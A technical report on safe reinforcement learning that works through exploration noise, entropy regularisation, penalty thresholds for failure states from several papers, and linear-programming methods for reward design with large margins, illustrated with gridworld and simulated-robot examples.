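Many learning agents explore by taking the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a uniformly random action otherwise. If an agent acts at random on 5% of its moves, then in a state where four of the five actions are forbidden, random moves alone make it violate the constraint on 4% of its visits. Raising the reward margin from 0.1 to 1,000 does not lower this rate. To bring it below 0.1%, the designer has to reduce random moves to below 0.125%, remove the forbidden actions, or keep the agent away from the state.

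The choices of an agent that takes worse actions with small probability also reveal less about the reward than those of an entropy-regularised agent. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that such a policy indicates only which action is best, not how much better it is. If an entropy-regularised agent takes an allowed action 1,000 times as often as a forbidden one at τ = 0.1, their soft values differ by 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69. A designer can therefore check the soft gap for an entropy-regularised agent by counting its actions, although very rare violations take many runs to count.

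A larger penalty can still help if the agent accounts for its own random moves when choosing a route. Suppose a path runs along the edge of a cliff for ten cells, and 5% of moves go in one of four directions chosen at random. The chance of falling is then 1.25% per cell and 11.8% in total. If a detour away from the edge earns 2 less reward, the agent prefers it once the penalty for falling exceeds about 17, ignoring discounting. The agent then avoids the cells along the edge, though the chance of falling from any one of them is unchanged.

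Whether an agent learns the more robust behaviour depends on the algorithm. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, recall a textbook cliff example. An agent trained with SARSA learned the values of the policy it actually followed, including its random moves, and chose the more robust behaviour. An agent trained with Q-learning learned the values of always acting optimally and chose the optimal but less robust route.

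### How entropy keeps an agent away from constraints

Massiani and colleagues show that an entropy-regularised agent can learn to keep its distance from constraint boundaries even when trained without external disturbances. They first consider an agent that cannot take unsafe actions. In a state with n safe actions, its policy can have an entropy of at most ln n. Because the agent is rewarded for entropy, it has a reason to avoid states where constraints leave it few options, and states that tend to lead there.

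In one example, an agent moves through a grid with a fenced cliff. Next to the cliff it has three actions instead of four, so its maximum entropy there is ln 3 = 1.10, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 elsewhere. A temperature of 4, one of the plotted settings, scales this difference to 1.15 per move, which is slightly larger in magnitude than the reward of -1 for each move. As the temperature rises, the most likely route moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. If only entropy counts, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner instead of the target.

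They also tested agents with penalties in place of fences on two simulated control tasks. In the first, the agent gets the most reward by leaning a pendulum towards 40° from upright, and fails if it passes 90°. In the second, a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling into an unhealthy posture. The penalty was 90 for the pendulum, but for the robot the paper gives 500 in its text and 300 in its list of settings.

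Massiani and colleagues trained 25 agents at each temperature with soft actor-critic, a deep learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. In the tests, each agent took the most likely action under its policy (the mode) instead of sampling one, and random disturbances were added to every action. The table gives the average share of 100 test runs without a failure. A noise level of 1 means disturbances between -1 and 1, which is half the range of the pendulum's actions and the full range of the hopper's.

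| Training temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Raising the temperature helped a lot up to 0.9, but most results were worse at 1.0. The hopper results also varied widely between training runs. Returns fell as the temperature rose, because the pendulum stayed closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. Some hopper agents trained at high temperatures satisfied the constraint but failed the task, because they stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

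The explanation in terms of safe options is plausible but only partly proven. Massiani and colleagues prove that the discounted entropy of the best safe policy never falls as the temperature rises. They rely on experiments, not a proof, for the claim that a policy with more entropy withstands more noise.

### Why a penalty gives δ-safety

If no actions are blocked, a penalty has to deter the agent from unsafe ones. A large enough finite penalty makes an exactly optimal controller fully safe, but an entropy-regularised agent still gives every unsafe action a positive probability. Massiani and colleagues therefore aim for δ-safety. A policy is δ-safe if, in states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, each action that would make failure unavoidable has a probability of at most δ. This δ bounds the probability of each action separately, rather than a value error, so in a state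 with four such actions the total chance of taking one of them can be as high as 4δ.

They prove that, in deterministic environments, a finite penalty achieves δ-safety for any δ > 0. A large enough penalty also brings the probabilities of the safe actions as close as desired to those of the fenced agent. For δ-safety, their proof gives a sufficient penalty of the form

[u₁ - v₁ + τ(u₂ + ln(1/δ))] / u₃.

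The difference u₁ - v₁ covers the ordinary reward an agent might gain by failing, u₂ covers the entropy it might gain, and u₃ is the smallest discounted amount of penalty, per unit, that follows an unsafe action. As in the logarithmic rule, the penalty grows in proportion to the temperature and only logarithmically in 1/δ.

The formula gives a larger margin than necessary because u₂ is |A| ln|A|/(1-γ), while the discounted entropy is at most ln|A|/(1-γ). With τ = 0.1, five actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.001 and u₃ = 1, the temperature-dependent part of the margin is 8.7. Using the tighter entropy bound reduces it to 2.3.

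What happens after a failure also affects how large the penalty must be. In the cliff experiments without a fence, an agent that falls in stays there forever but keeps receiving an entropy bonus because all four actions remain available. With a discount factor of 0.95, this bonus totals 27.7 times the temperature, the same as in the target. Falling in also ends the reward of -1 per move, so without a penalty the cliff is as attractive as the target. Any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small as the temperature rises.

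If a failure ends the run, the agent stops collecting entropy, and this loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. The allowance γτ ln|A|/(1-γ) in the logarithmic rule then disappears for violating actions that end the run immediately. With the earlier numbers, the required gap in ordinary values falls from 2.28 to 0.83.

The designer can also remove the remaining risk by deploying the policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action, as Massiani and colleagues did in their tests. They prove that the mode is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. The best allowed action must have a higher soft value than every violating one, which is guaranteed if the action gap g exceeds γτ ln|A|/(1-γ), or 1.45 in the example. If the agent's soft-value estimates may be off by up to 0.05, the 2δ condition for greedy planners adds 0.1, so a gap above 1.55 is enough.

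## How large a penalty for entering a failure state must be

The most common synthesised reward is an ordinary task reward plus a penalty for failure. The penalty threshold is the penalty above which every exactly optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can. In the shortcut example the threshold was 0.09, and it was easy to find because the agent had only two routes. Three published formulas give a sufficient penalty for whole classes of environments, using quantities such as the range of rewards and the time until failure. All three are meant for exactly optimal agents, so a designer who needs a margin has to make the penalty larger than the formula gives.

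### Failure within a known number of steps

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) studies deterministic environments in which the designer lists the unsafe states. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. The paper's example is a car that is already too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop in time. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives a reward of -C on every step. At γ = 0.9, this is equivalent to a single penalty of 10C on arrival.

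Suppose failure always follows an unsafe action within H steps. At best, the agent collects the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then -C forever, so an unsafe action is worth at most

[r_max(1 - γ^H) - Cγ^H] / (1 - γ).

After a safe action the agent can avoid failure forever. At worst it earns the lowest reward, r_min, on every step, so a safe action is worth at least r_min/(1 - γ). The safe action is therefore better whenever

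C > (r_max - r_min)/γ^H - r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the penalty C must exceed 1.87, which puts the reward for failure more than 2.87 below the best ordinary reward. If ordinary rewards run from -1 to 0, C must exceed 2.87. If they run from 2 to 3, a reward of 0 in the failure state is low enough, because an agent that fails gives up all the ordinary rewards it would have earned. Many simulated robots receive a constant bonus for staying upright, which raises ordinary rewards in this way. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already encode the safety goal.

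The designer has to count H from the unsafe action, as in the proof. Under the paper's stated assumption, H starts one step later, at the irrecoverable state that follows. If failure can take ten steps from that state, H should be 11, and the threshold rises to 2.19.

The formula often requires a larger penalty than necessary, because it compares the best possible route to failure with the worst possible way of staying safe. Suppose entering the forbidden cell in the shortcut example ends the run. The shortcut then never reaches the goal, so it is worth 0 even without a penalty, while the safe path is worth 0.81. The formula still requires C to exceed 0.11.

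### The extra penalty for a margin

With C = 1.88, the bounds guarantee an action gap of only 0.042. A greedy planner with a value error of 0.05 needs a gap above 0.1, so it might still choose the unsafe action.

Thomas and colleagues do not calculate the penalty for a larger gap, but it follows from their two bounds. For an action gap of at least g, the lower bound for safe actions has to be at least g above the upper bound for unsafe ones. Solving for C gives

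C ≥ (r_max - r_min)/γ^H - r_max + g(1 - γ)/γ^H.

The last term is the amount the margin adds to C. For g = 5 and the same numbers as before, it is 1.43, so C rises from 1.87 to 3.30. This is enough for a greedy planner whose value error is below 2.5. If the penalty is instead applied once, on arrival, it rises from 18.7 to 33.0.

| Steps from unsafe action to failure | Threshold for C, γ = 0.9 | C for a gap of 5, γ = 0.9 | Threshold for C, γ = 0.99 | C for a gap of 5, γ = 0.99 |
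|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 3.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 7.23 | 11.34 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 193 | 290 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

When γ = 0.99, a penalty of C on every step adds up to 100C, so these penalties are larger than they look. For H = 10, the equivalent one-time penalty is 10.6 at the threshold and 16.1 with the margin.

If the designer knows only that the agent's return from the start may be up to ε below optimal, discounting applies both to the time before the unsafe action and to the time between that action and the failure. If ε = 0.05 and the agent reaches the decision after 50 moves, the gap there must be 9.7, as before. If failure follows within ten steps, C must exceed 4.65.

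The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested uses the threshold without a margin. It learns several neural-network models of the environment, simulates ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They handle model errors separately. In their proof, the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the planner values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action is worth at least r_min/(1 - γ) even on this estimate, the greedy action is safe. The proof assumes that the planner computes these pessimistic values exactly. It does not cover the tested algorithm, which averages over the models because the worst case seemed too conservative and hindered exploration. On four simulated robots, with five training runs each, the algorithm earned competitive returns with fewer safety violations than several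 existing methods.

### The viability kernel

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. An agent that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time, whatever it does. In a finite deterministic MDP with known transitions, the designer can find the kernel by working backwards from the failure states, the same method used for states in which every action is forbidden.

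Their reward charges a single penalty p on failure, after which the run ends. They ask when every optimal policy for this reward is also the best of the safe policies. A sufficient condition is that any action that leaves the kernel is worth less than any action that stays in it, if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. Let T be the longest possible time from a state outside the kernel to failure. The condition holds if p is above

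p\* = [R_U(1 - γ^(T+1))/(1 - γ) + (R_out - R_in)/γ - V_low] / γ^T.

Here R_U is the highest reward in any state outside the kernel, R_out is the highest reward for an action that leaves the kernel or is taken outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside. V_low is the best safe policy's lowest value in the kernel. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9, T = 9 and V_low = 0, the threshold is 19.7. This agrees with the single penalty of 18.7 from the previous formula, because T = 9 corresponds to H = 10 and the threshold is higher by the ordinary reward of 1 that the agent can now also receive in the failure state. A gap of g adds g/γ^(T+1) to the threshold, by the same reasoning as before, so a gap of 5 adds 14.3.

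A designer who knows more about the task can use a smaller penalty. If the designer knows that the best safe policy is worth at least 5 from every state in the kernel, the threshold given by the formula falls from 19.7 to 6.8.

T has a large effect because the penalty, after discounting, has to outweigh all the reward the agent collects before it fails. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of a shelf, which takes up to five units. If it drives off the near edge, it receives a reward of 1 per unit of time while it falls and the penalty when it lands. When the weight of future rewards shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, their formula gives a threshold of 4.4 for a fall lasting one unit and 39 for a fall lasting three. A penalty of about 1 would be enough if it applied at the edge. They therefore recommend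 penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable.

The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In one simulation, a satellite with a radial thruster fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Its penalty thresholds were computed with a discount factor of 0.6. With a reward of 1 for staying exactly at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. With a reward of 1 for being near the target altitude at any speed, the threshold rose to 111, because a satellite that is about to fail can collect the reward as it flies past. With a different reward, which subtracted 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster, the threshold was 136. Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning, and they must recalculate the penalty when they do.

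### Why larger penalties keep the best safe policy

A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on p. Once p exceeds the threshold, every optimal policy is safe, and the optimal value in the kernel is the best return that a safe policy can achieve. Increasing p beyond the threshold lowers only the values of policies that fail.

This argument requires that the agent can avoid failure with certainty. If every policy has some risk of failing, they all incur part of the penalty, and a larger penalty can push the agent towards longer detours. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties in such environments to make the policy worse for the original task. They also show that penalties do not work for constraints that allow a fixed positive risk, for the same reason that no reward makes an agent take the shortcut in exactly 10% of runs.

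They leave approximation errors out of the analysis to concentrate on exact value functions. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be preferable in practice, because very large ones can cause numerical problems and poor exploration. With a neural network, the values inside and outside the kernel are no longer independent, so the argument no longer holds. They describe whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case as an important open question.

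The 2δ condition guarantees that a greedy planner stays in the kernel if the penalty p exceeds p\* + 2δ/γ^(T+1), but δ may grow with the penalty. If p\* is 19.7 and δ is 10% of p, the guarantee holds only when p exceeds 46. If δ is 18% of p, no penalty is large enough, because each extra unit of penalty adds 0.349 to the guaranteed gap but 0.36 to the required gap.

### The Minmax penalty

Both formulas assume a deterministic environment. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows random transitions and considers undiscounted tasks that end at a goal or an unsafe state. Since some risk may be unavoidable, it defines a policy as safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state.

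Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, written κ here to distinguish it from the penalty C, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. For each pair of policies, one finds the state in which this chance differs most, and κ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The Minmax penalty sets the reward for entering an unsafe state to

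min{R_min, (R_min - R_max) D/κ},

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards.

Taken literally, the definition makes κ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, for instance when the agent can pass a hazard on either side. The paper avoids this in its example by counting only "relevant" policies. Defining κ as the smallest difference above zero solves the problem in general.

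The first half of the paper's theorem is that optimal policies are safe if the reward for failure is below this value. A policy with more risk than necessary can gain at most (R_max - R_min)D in ordinary reward. But in some state its probability of failure is at least κ higher than the safest policy's, so it loses at least κ times the penalty there. If the penalty is larger than (R_max - R_min)D/κ, the loss exceeds the gain. By the same argument, raising the penalty by a further m/κ makes the safest policy better by at least m in that state.

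This reasoning works only if the range of rewards includes 0. Suppose every ordinary step has a reward of -1, the goal is two steps away and the hazard is one step away. Then R_max - R_min is 0 and the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the penalty must exceed 2 for the agent to prefer the goal. The paper's learning algorithm avoids this case by starting its estimate of R_max at 0.

The paper's main example is a chain. From the start, action a₁ leads to a middle state with probability 1-p and to an unsafe state with probability p, while a₂ has these probabilities reversed. From the middle state, each move reaches the goal with probability 1-p and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The agent receives -1 for each ordinary move and 0 after the run ends. If p is below 0.5, a₁ is the safe choice. Reaching the goal through the middle state takes 1 + 1/(1-p) moves on average, so a₁ is optimal when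 the penalty exceeds this number.

| p | Diameter | Controllability | Minmax penalty | True threshold | Gap at the Minmax penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 | 1.47 |

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the formula with a penalty 10⁻¹⁰ larger than the Minmax value. At p = 0, the safe route is then better by just 10⁻¹⁰. Value iteration run to convergence can detect this difference, but an agent with a value error of one billionth may choose either route. At the other values of p in the table, the gap is usable, but only because the formula overestimates the true threshold.

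### Smaller penalties that are still safe

A penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty can still make the optimal policy safe, contrary to the second half of the theorem. In the chain with p = 0.25, the Minmax penalty is 4. With a penalty of only 3, a₁ is worth -2.5 and a₂ is worth -2.83, so the optimal policy is still safe. The paper's plots also show that when p is close to 0.5, about half the Minmax penalty is enough.

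The claim also fails without randomness if the goal is nearer than the hazard. Suppose the goal is one step from the start and the hazard is two steps away in the other direction. Each ordinary step costs 1, and R_max is 0. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the Minmax penalty is 2. With a penalty of 1, walking to the goal returns -1 and walking to the hazard returns -2, so the optimal policy is safe, as it would be with any positive penalty.

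One could read the theorem as a claim about the worst task reward within the range. In this example, the worst case gives a reward of 0 for the first step towards the hazard and −1 for reaching the goal. Even then, a penalty just above 1 is enough, which is half of what the formula gives. The proof makes a sign error by replacing a difference between two failure probabilities, which cannot be positive at that point, with a positive number.

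Later versions of the work drop the exact claim. A poster also titled *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that gives safe optimal policies for all task rewards. It gives lower and upper bounds for this penalty instead of a formula, and states that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. The abstract of the journal version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), mentions only a practical rule for learning a penalty. The project's code page, *rosarl* by geraudnt, still describes the penalty as a strict bound. The formula gives a sufficient penalty when the rewards include 0, but a smaller one may also be safe.

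### Learning the penalty in a lava grid

Under the practical rule, the agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty, or the lowest reward if that is more severe. The rule does not require D or κ, and it treats κ as 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the value estimates, which raises the penalty. The rule adds no margin, so it does not ensure that the action gap exceeds the agent's value error.

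Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the rule in a small grid with a goal, a wall and a lava cell. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step gives a reward of -0.1, and a random action replaces the chosen one with probability 0.25. They trained agents with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

They also tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in this grid. With small penalties, the agents learned unsafe policies that ended their runs early in the lava. With large penalties, the agents were safer but took more steps to converge, partly because of how large margins affect learning. The learned penalty lay between these extremes and balanced failure rate and training time well.

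As the chance of a random action rose from 0 to 0.5, the agents learned larger penalties, roughly between 1.2 and 2.8. The failure rate still rose with the noise, because the agent starts next to the lava and cannot always avoid it. These penalties are much smaller than the theorem's formula would give. Task rewards span 1.1, so the Minmax penalty is at least 3.3 if any policy takes three or more steps on average, and far larger if any policy wanders for long. The smaller penalties worked well, which is further evidence that the formula does not give the true threshold.

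### Results in Safety Gym

The larger experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the main task, a robot drives to a series of goals on a plane with several hazards, and a collision ends the episode with a reward of -1. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps. The comparison included TRPO, a standard deep learning algorithm, as well as CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which limit a separate safety cost. The limit was 0 for both. The new method was TRPO with the learned penalty in place of the -1.

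After more than 8 million training steps, the three existing methods earned high returns but still collided often. They had learned risky policies that collected reward quickly in short episodes. With the learned penalty, the failure rate and the total number of collisions were much lower. Returns were also lower, because the task rewards every movement towards the goal and the safer robot took longer routes. The paper averages these results over ten runs, but the code page lists three random seeds.

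The comparison with plain TRPO mainly shows that a penalty of 1 is too small. The plotted returns go up to about 12, so a robot can easily earn more by taking risks than it loses in a collision. The experiment does not include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from learning the penalty rather than raising it. Massiani and colleagues cite an independent benchmark in which penalty methods found useful, constraint-satisfying policies in Safety Gym and outperformed CPO, which suggests that a good fixed penalty might do well.

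In another task, a robot had to drive round one large hazard. The researchers replaced its actions with random ones at rates of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with five training runs at each rate. The noise had little effect on the failure rate or the return, probably because a single large obstacle is easy to avoid by a wide distance.

The method did less well in the original version of the main task, where the robot can drive through a hazard and continue. Every episode then lasts 1,000 steps, and the learned penalty applies on each step the robot spends in a hazard. The method still had fewer violations than the others, whose cost limit was now 25 per episode, but it struggled to earn reward. The theory does not cover this case, since it assumes that a failure ends the run and is penalized once.

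## Computing the reward with the largest margin

The penalty formulas cover whole classes of environments, so they have to allow for the worst case in each class. A designer who knows the transition probabilities of one MDP can instead compute the rewards that give the largest margin in that MDP. The value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so finding the best rewards is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs quickly.

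### From acceptable policies to a linear program

Let ρ^π(s, a) be the discounted visit count of policy π in state s, counting only the visits on which it takes action a. The start-state value is then

V^π(s₀) = Σ_{s,a} ρ^π(s, a) r(s, a).

The counts depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so the designer can compute them before choosing any rewards. In the shortcut example at γ = 0.9, the three moves on the safe path have counts of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the two moves on the shortcut have counts of 1 and 0.9.

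The algorithm of Abel and colleagues starts from a list of acceptable deterministic policies and has five steps.

1. Compute the visit counts of every policy on the list.
2. Find the fringe, which consists of all policies off the list that differ from a listed policy in exactly one state, and compute their visit counts too.
3. Require all listed policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to be worth at least m less.
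5. Choose the rewards that make m as large as possible. If the largest m is positive, these rewards realise the task. If it is zero, no reward does.

These steps implement the main condition, under which all acceptable policies are optimal. For the looser condition, the designer drops the equations in step 3 and requires every listed policy to beat every fringe policy by m.

With 12 states and 4 actions, there are 16.8 million deterministic policies, but each has only 36 neighbours that differ in one state. The proof by Abel and colleagues bounds the fringe by the number of actions times the number of listed policies. This bound omits the number of states, but the fringe is still small enough to support their claim that the algorithm runs in polynomial time. However, that time is measured relative to the length of the list, which can be enormous. If the only constraint forbids one action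 in one state, at least 12.6 million of the 16.8 million policies are acceptable. The algorithm is therefore better suited to tasks with few acceptable policies than to tasks with a single prohibition.

The designer must also list both or neither of any two policies that differ only in states they never reach. Abel and colleagues give an example in which the designer lists one such policy and leaves out the other. The omitted policy is then in the fringe with the same visit counts as the listed one, so the largest m is zero. This report counts only reachable violations, so both policies are acceptable and the problem does not arise.

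One program can cover several environments with the same states and actions if the designer combines their constraints. Even if a reward exists for each environment, there may be none that works for all of them. Abel and colleagues show this with two environments in which the effects of "stay" and "switch" are swapped. The acceptable policies lead to one state in the first environment and to the other state in the second, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both. Rewarding the right action in each state works in this example, but Abel and colleagues suspect there are similar examples where such rewards fail too.

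### Why the rewards need a limit

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies the margin by the same constant. Without a limit on the rewards, the largest margin m is therefore either zero or infinite. It is infinite exactly when the task is achievable, and the program then has no optimal solution.

Neither the pseudocode nor the appendix of Abel and colleagues states a limit. The appendix explains only that the program needs a positive m because a reward of zero everywhere would otherwise satisfy all the constraints. In the version for trajectories, the inequality also has the wrong sign, so a larger m makes it easier to satisfy. Since their grid experiment used a finite reward, their code presumably contained a limit that the paper does not mention. The simplest way to add one is to require every reward to lie between -1 and 1.

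The type of limit on the rewards determines what the solution looks like. If each reward can be anything between -1 and 1, the solution tends to set many rewards to -1 or 1. If the designer instead limits the sum of the absolute rewards to 1, the largest margin in the shortcut example is 1, and a single reward of -1 for entering the forbidden cell achieves it. Rewards with few nonzero values are easier to read and check.

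Rewards must be able to take any value within the limit. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard.

With a limit in place, the solution lies as deep as possible, measured by m, inside the region of rewards that work, whereas the interior-point allocations of Wu and colleagues can lie anywhere inside their region.

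### Policies that differ in several actions

The program compares acceptable policies only with the fringe, the policies one action away from them, but Abel and colleagues prove that every other policy off the list is also worth at least m less than the listed ones. Any policy off the list can be improved one state at a time, without ever lowering its value, until it is optimal. The optimal policy must be on the list, because a path of improvements that starts from a listed policy can never enter the fringe, where every policy is worth less. The path must therefore cross from the fringe to the list at some point. The last policy before the crossing is worth at least m less than the listed ones, and the starting policy is worth no more than that last policy.

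This proof requires the fringe of every acceptable policy. Comparing a single target policy only with the violating policies one action away would save time, but it can miss violating policies that are further away. In the two-state example where only BB violates the constraint, the target could be AA. Its neighbours AB and BA are both acceptable, so the program would place no constraints on the reward, and BB could be optimal.

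A designer with a single target policy can use action values instead. In every state, the target's action must be at least as good as each allowed alternative and at least g better than each forbidden one, assuming the agent follows the target afterwards. This takes 36 inequalities for 12 states and 4 actions. If they all hold, the target is optimal and every forbidden action has a gap of at least g. By the performance difference lemma, the loss of a policy that differs from the target in several states is the sum of its action gaps, weighted by how often it visits each state, so further mistakes can only add to the loss.

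### The grid experiment

The experiment with the goal and fire cells, described at the start of this report, used the first version of the algorithm. The grid was four cells by three, and a slip sent the agent to either side with equal probability. During training, the agent took a random action on 20% of its moves and used a fixed learning rate of 0.1. Each run had 250 episodes of ten moves, so the agent learned from 2,500 moves.

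After every episode, Abel and colleagues took the greedy policy and counted the states it reached where its action differed from that of the nearer of the two acceptable policies. The paper does not report the margin or vary it, so the experiment confirms that the algorithm produces a usable reward but gives no evidence about how much a larger margin helps.

### The largest margin in the shortcut example

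Suppose the designer can choose a reward between -1 and 1 for each move separately. The largest margin comes from paying 1 for every move on the safe path and -1 for every move on the shortcut:

(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) - (-1 - 0.9) = 2.71 + 1.9 = 4.61.

Returns can lie in a range of width 20, so the relative margin is 0.23. That is more than twice the limit of 0.1 that applies when the designer keeps a goal reward of 1 and raises only the penalty. The margin is larger because the reward is spread over the whole route. But this reward also specifies the route, and a designer who already has a task reward may prefer to change that reward as little as possible.

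Now suppose the designer can set only two numbers, a reward G for entering the goal and a reward F for entering the forbidden cell. If the agent has only the two routes, the margin is

0.81G - (F + 0.9G) = -F - 0.09G.

The margin is largest, at 1.09, when the rewards for the goal and the forbidden cell are both -1. The safe path is then worth -0.81 and the shortcut -1.9. Punishing the agent for reaching the goal increases the margin because the shortcut gets there one move earlier, so its punishment is discounted less. If the agent can also wait in the start cell, waiting forever earns 0 and becomes the best acceptable policy. The margin over the shortcut rises to 1.9, but an optimal agent avoids the forbidden cell by never leaving the start cell, so it never does its task.

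To prevent this, the designer has to make the task one of the constraints by treating waiting forever as a violation. The safe path must now have a higher value than both the shortcut and waiting forever, which has value 0, so the margin is the smaller of -F - 0.09G and 0.81G. The best choice is G = 1 and F = -1, with a margin of 0.81.

| What the designer can set | Does waiting forever count as a violation? | Largest margin | Optimal behaviour |
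|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for each move | Yes | 4.61 | Takes the safe path |
| A reward for each move | No | 11.9 | Waits forever |
| Goal and forbidden cell only | Yes | 0.81 | Takes the safe path |
| Goal and forbidden cell only | No | 1.9 | Waits forever |

The problem remains even if the designer can choose every reward. If waiting is acceptable, the designer can give the agent a reward of 1 per move for waiting, which is worth 10, and the margin over the shortcut rises to 11.9. Maximising the margin favours the acceptable behaviour that is easiest to separate from a violation, which is often doing nothing.

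The designer can also use the program to detect when rewards of the permitted size can't enforce a constraint, for example because the hazard comes too late. If the largest margin is no more than ε for every acceptable target, the designer has to allow larger rewards or change something else, such as the discount factor.

### Margins in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes an expert's behaviour optimal. Many rewards do, including a reward of zero everywhere, so researchers needed a rule for choosing one, and several chose the reward with the largest margin. A designer can use the same methods with a policy that satisfies the constraints in place of the expert's.

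*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then derives algorithms for picking one. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates the linear program for a finite MDP. The program adds up, over all states, the margin by which the expert's action beats the second-best action, and subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It maximises this quantity while keeping the expert's policy optimal and every reward between -R_max and R_max. The λ term favours rewards that are zero in most states. Scaling the rewards scales both parts of the objective equally, so apart from ties, the solution either has at least one reward of magnitude R_max or, if λ is too large, is zero everywhere.

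To enforce constraints, a designer should maximise the smallest lead that the expert's action has over a forbidden one. Maximising the sum of the leads is risky. Leads of 5 and 0 in two states have a higher sum than leads of 2 and 2, but a lead of 0 leaves the agent indifferent between the expert's action and another, which may be forbidden.

Rewards in this program depend only on the state, so two actions with the same transition probabilities always have the same value. Such a reward cannot stop a robot from sounding its horn if the horn has no effect on the state. To prevent that, the designer has to reward actions directly or record the horn's use in the state.

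*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires a larger margin over worse policies. Each action in each state has a non-negative loss l(s, a), and the example policy must beat every other policy by at least the other policy's total discounted loss. For route planning, a natural loss is the number of cells a path visits that the teacher's path did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this loss so that nearby paths also counted as acceptable. Near a cliff, however, a path one cell to the side may be the one to prevent. They therefore also suggest marking particular actions as poor choices, which forces a large margin against them.

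Suppose the designer sets the loss to l for every forbidden action and to zero for all others. Every policy, randomised or not, then loses at least l times its discounted number of violations. An ε-optimal agent can therefore have at most ε/l discounted violations, a limit of the same form as the one for the action gap. In the shortcut example, l can be as large as 4.61 with a separate reward for each move, so an agent with ε = 0.05 takes the shortcut in at most 1.1% of runs. The condition requires only a small loss from a policy that violates the constraints rarely or late, so it does not by itself guarantee a policy margin above ε.

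Because the loss adds up over single actions, the designer does not have to list policies. The program includes an extra variable v(s) for each state, with the inequalities

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + l(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every action. These force v(s₀) to be at least as large as the reward plus loss of any policy. One more inequality requires the example policy to be worth at least v(s₀). For 12 states and 4 actions, 49 inequalities replace comparisons with 16.8 million policies.

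Ratliff and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared reward weights instead of limiting each reward. They let the example fall short of the required margin but penalise the shortfall. Allowing a shortfall makes sense when a teacher makes mistakes, but a designer with firm constraints should set it to zero. They tested the method on route planning over maps. Examples that kept to the road and examples that seemed to avoid being seen led to different cost maps, and a planner reproduced each behaviour in a part of the map not used for training.

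### Margins when the transition probabilities are estimates

A margin also protects against errors in the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio represent each alternative action in each state as a vector. A reward makes the chosen policy optimal if all these vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. If every such reward leaves some vector on the plane, the policy can only tie for optimal. A tiny estimation error can then make the policy suboptimal, and no finite number of samples rules this out.

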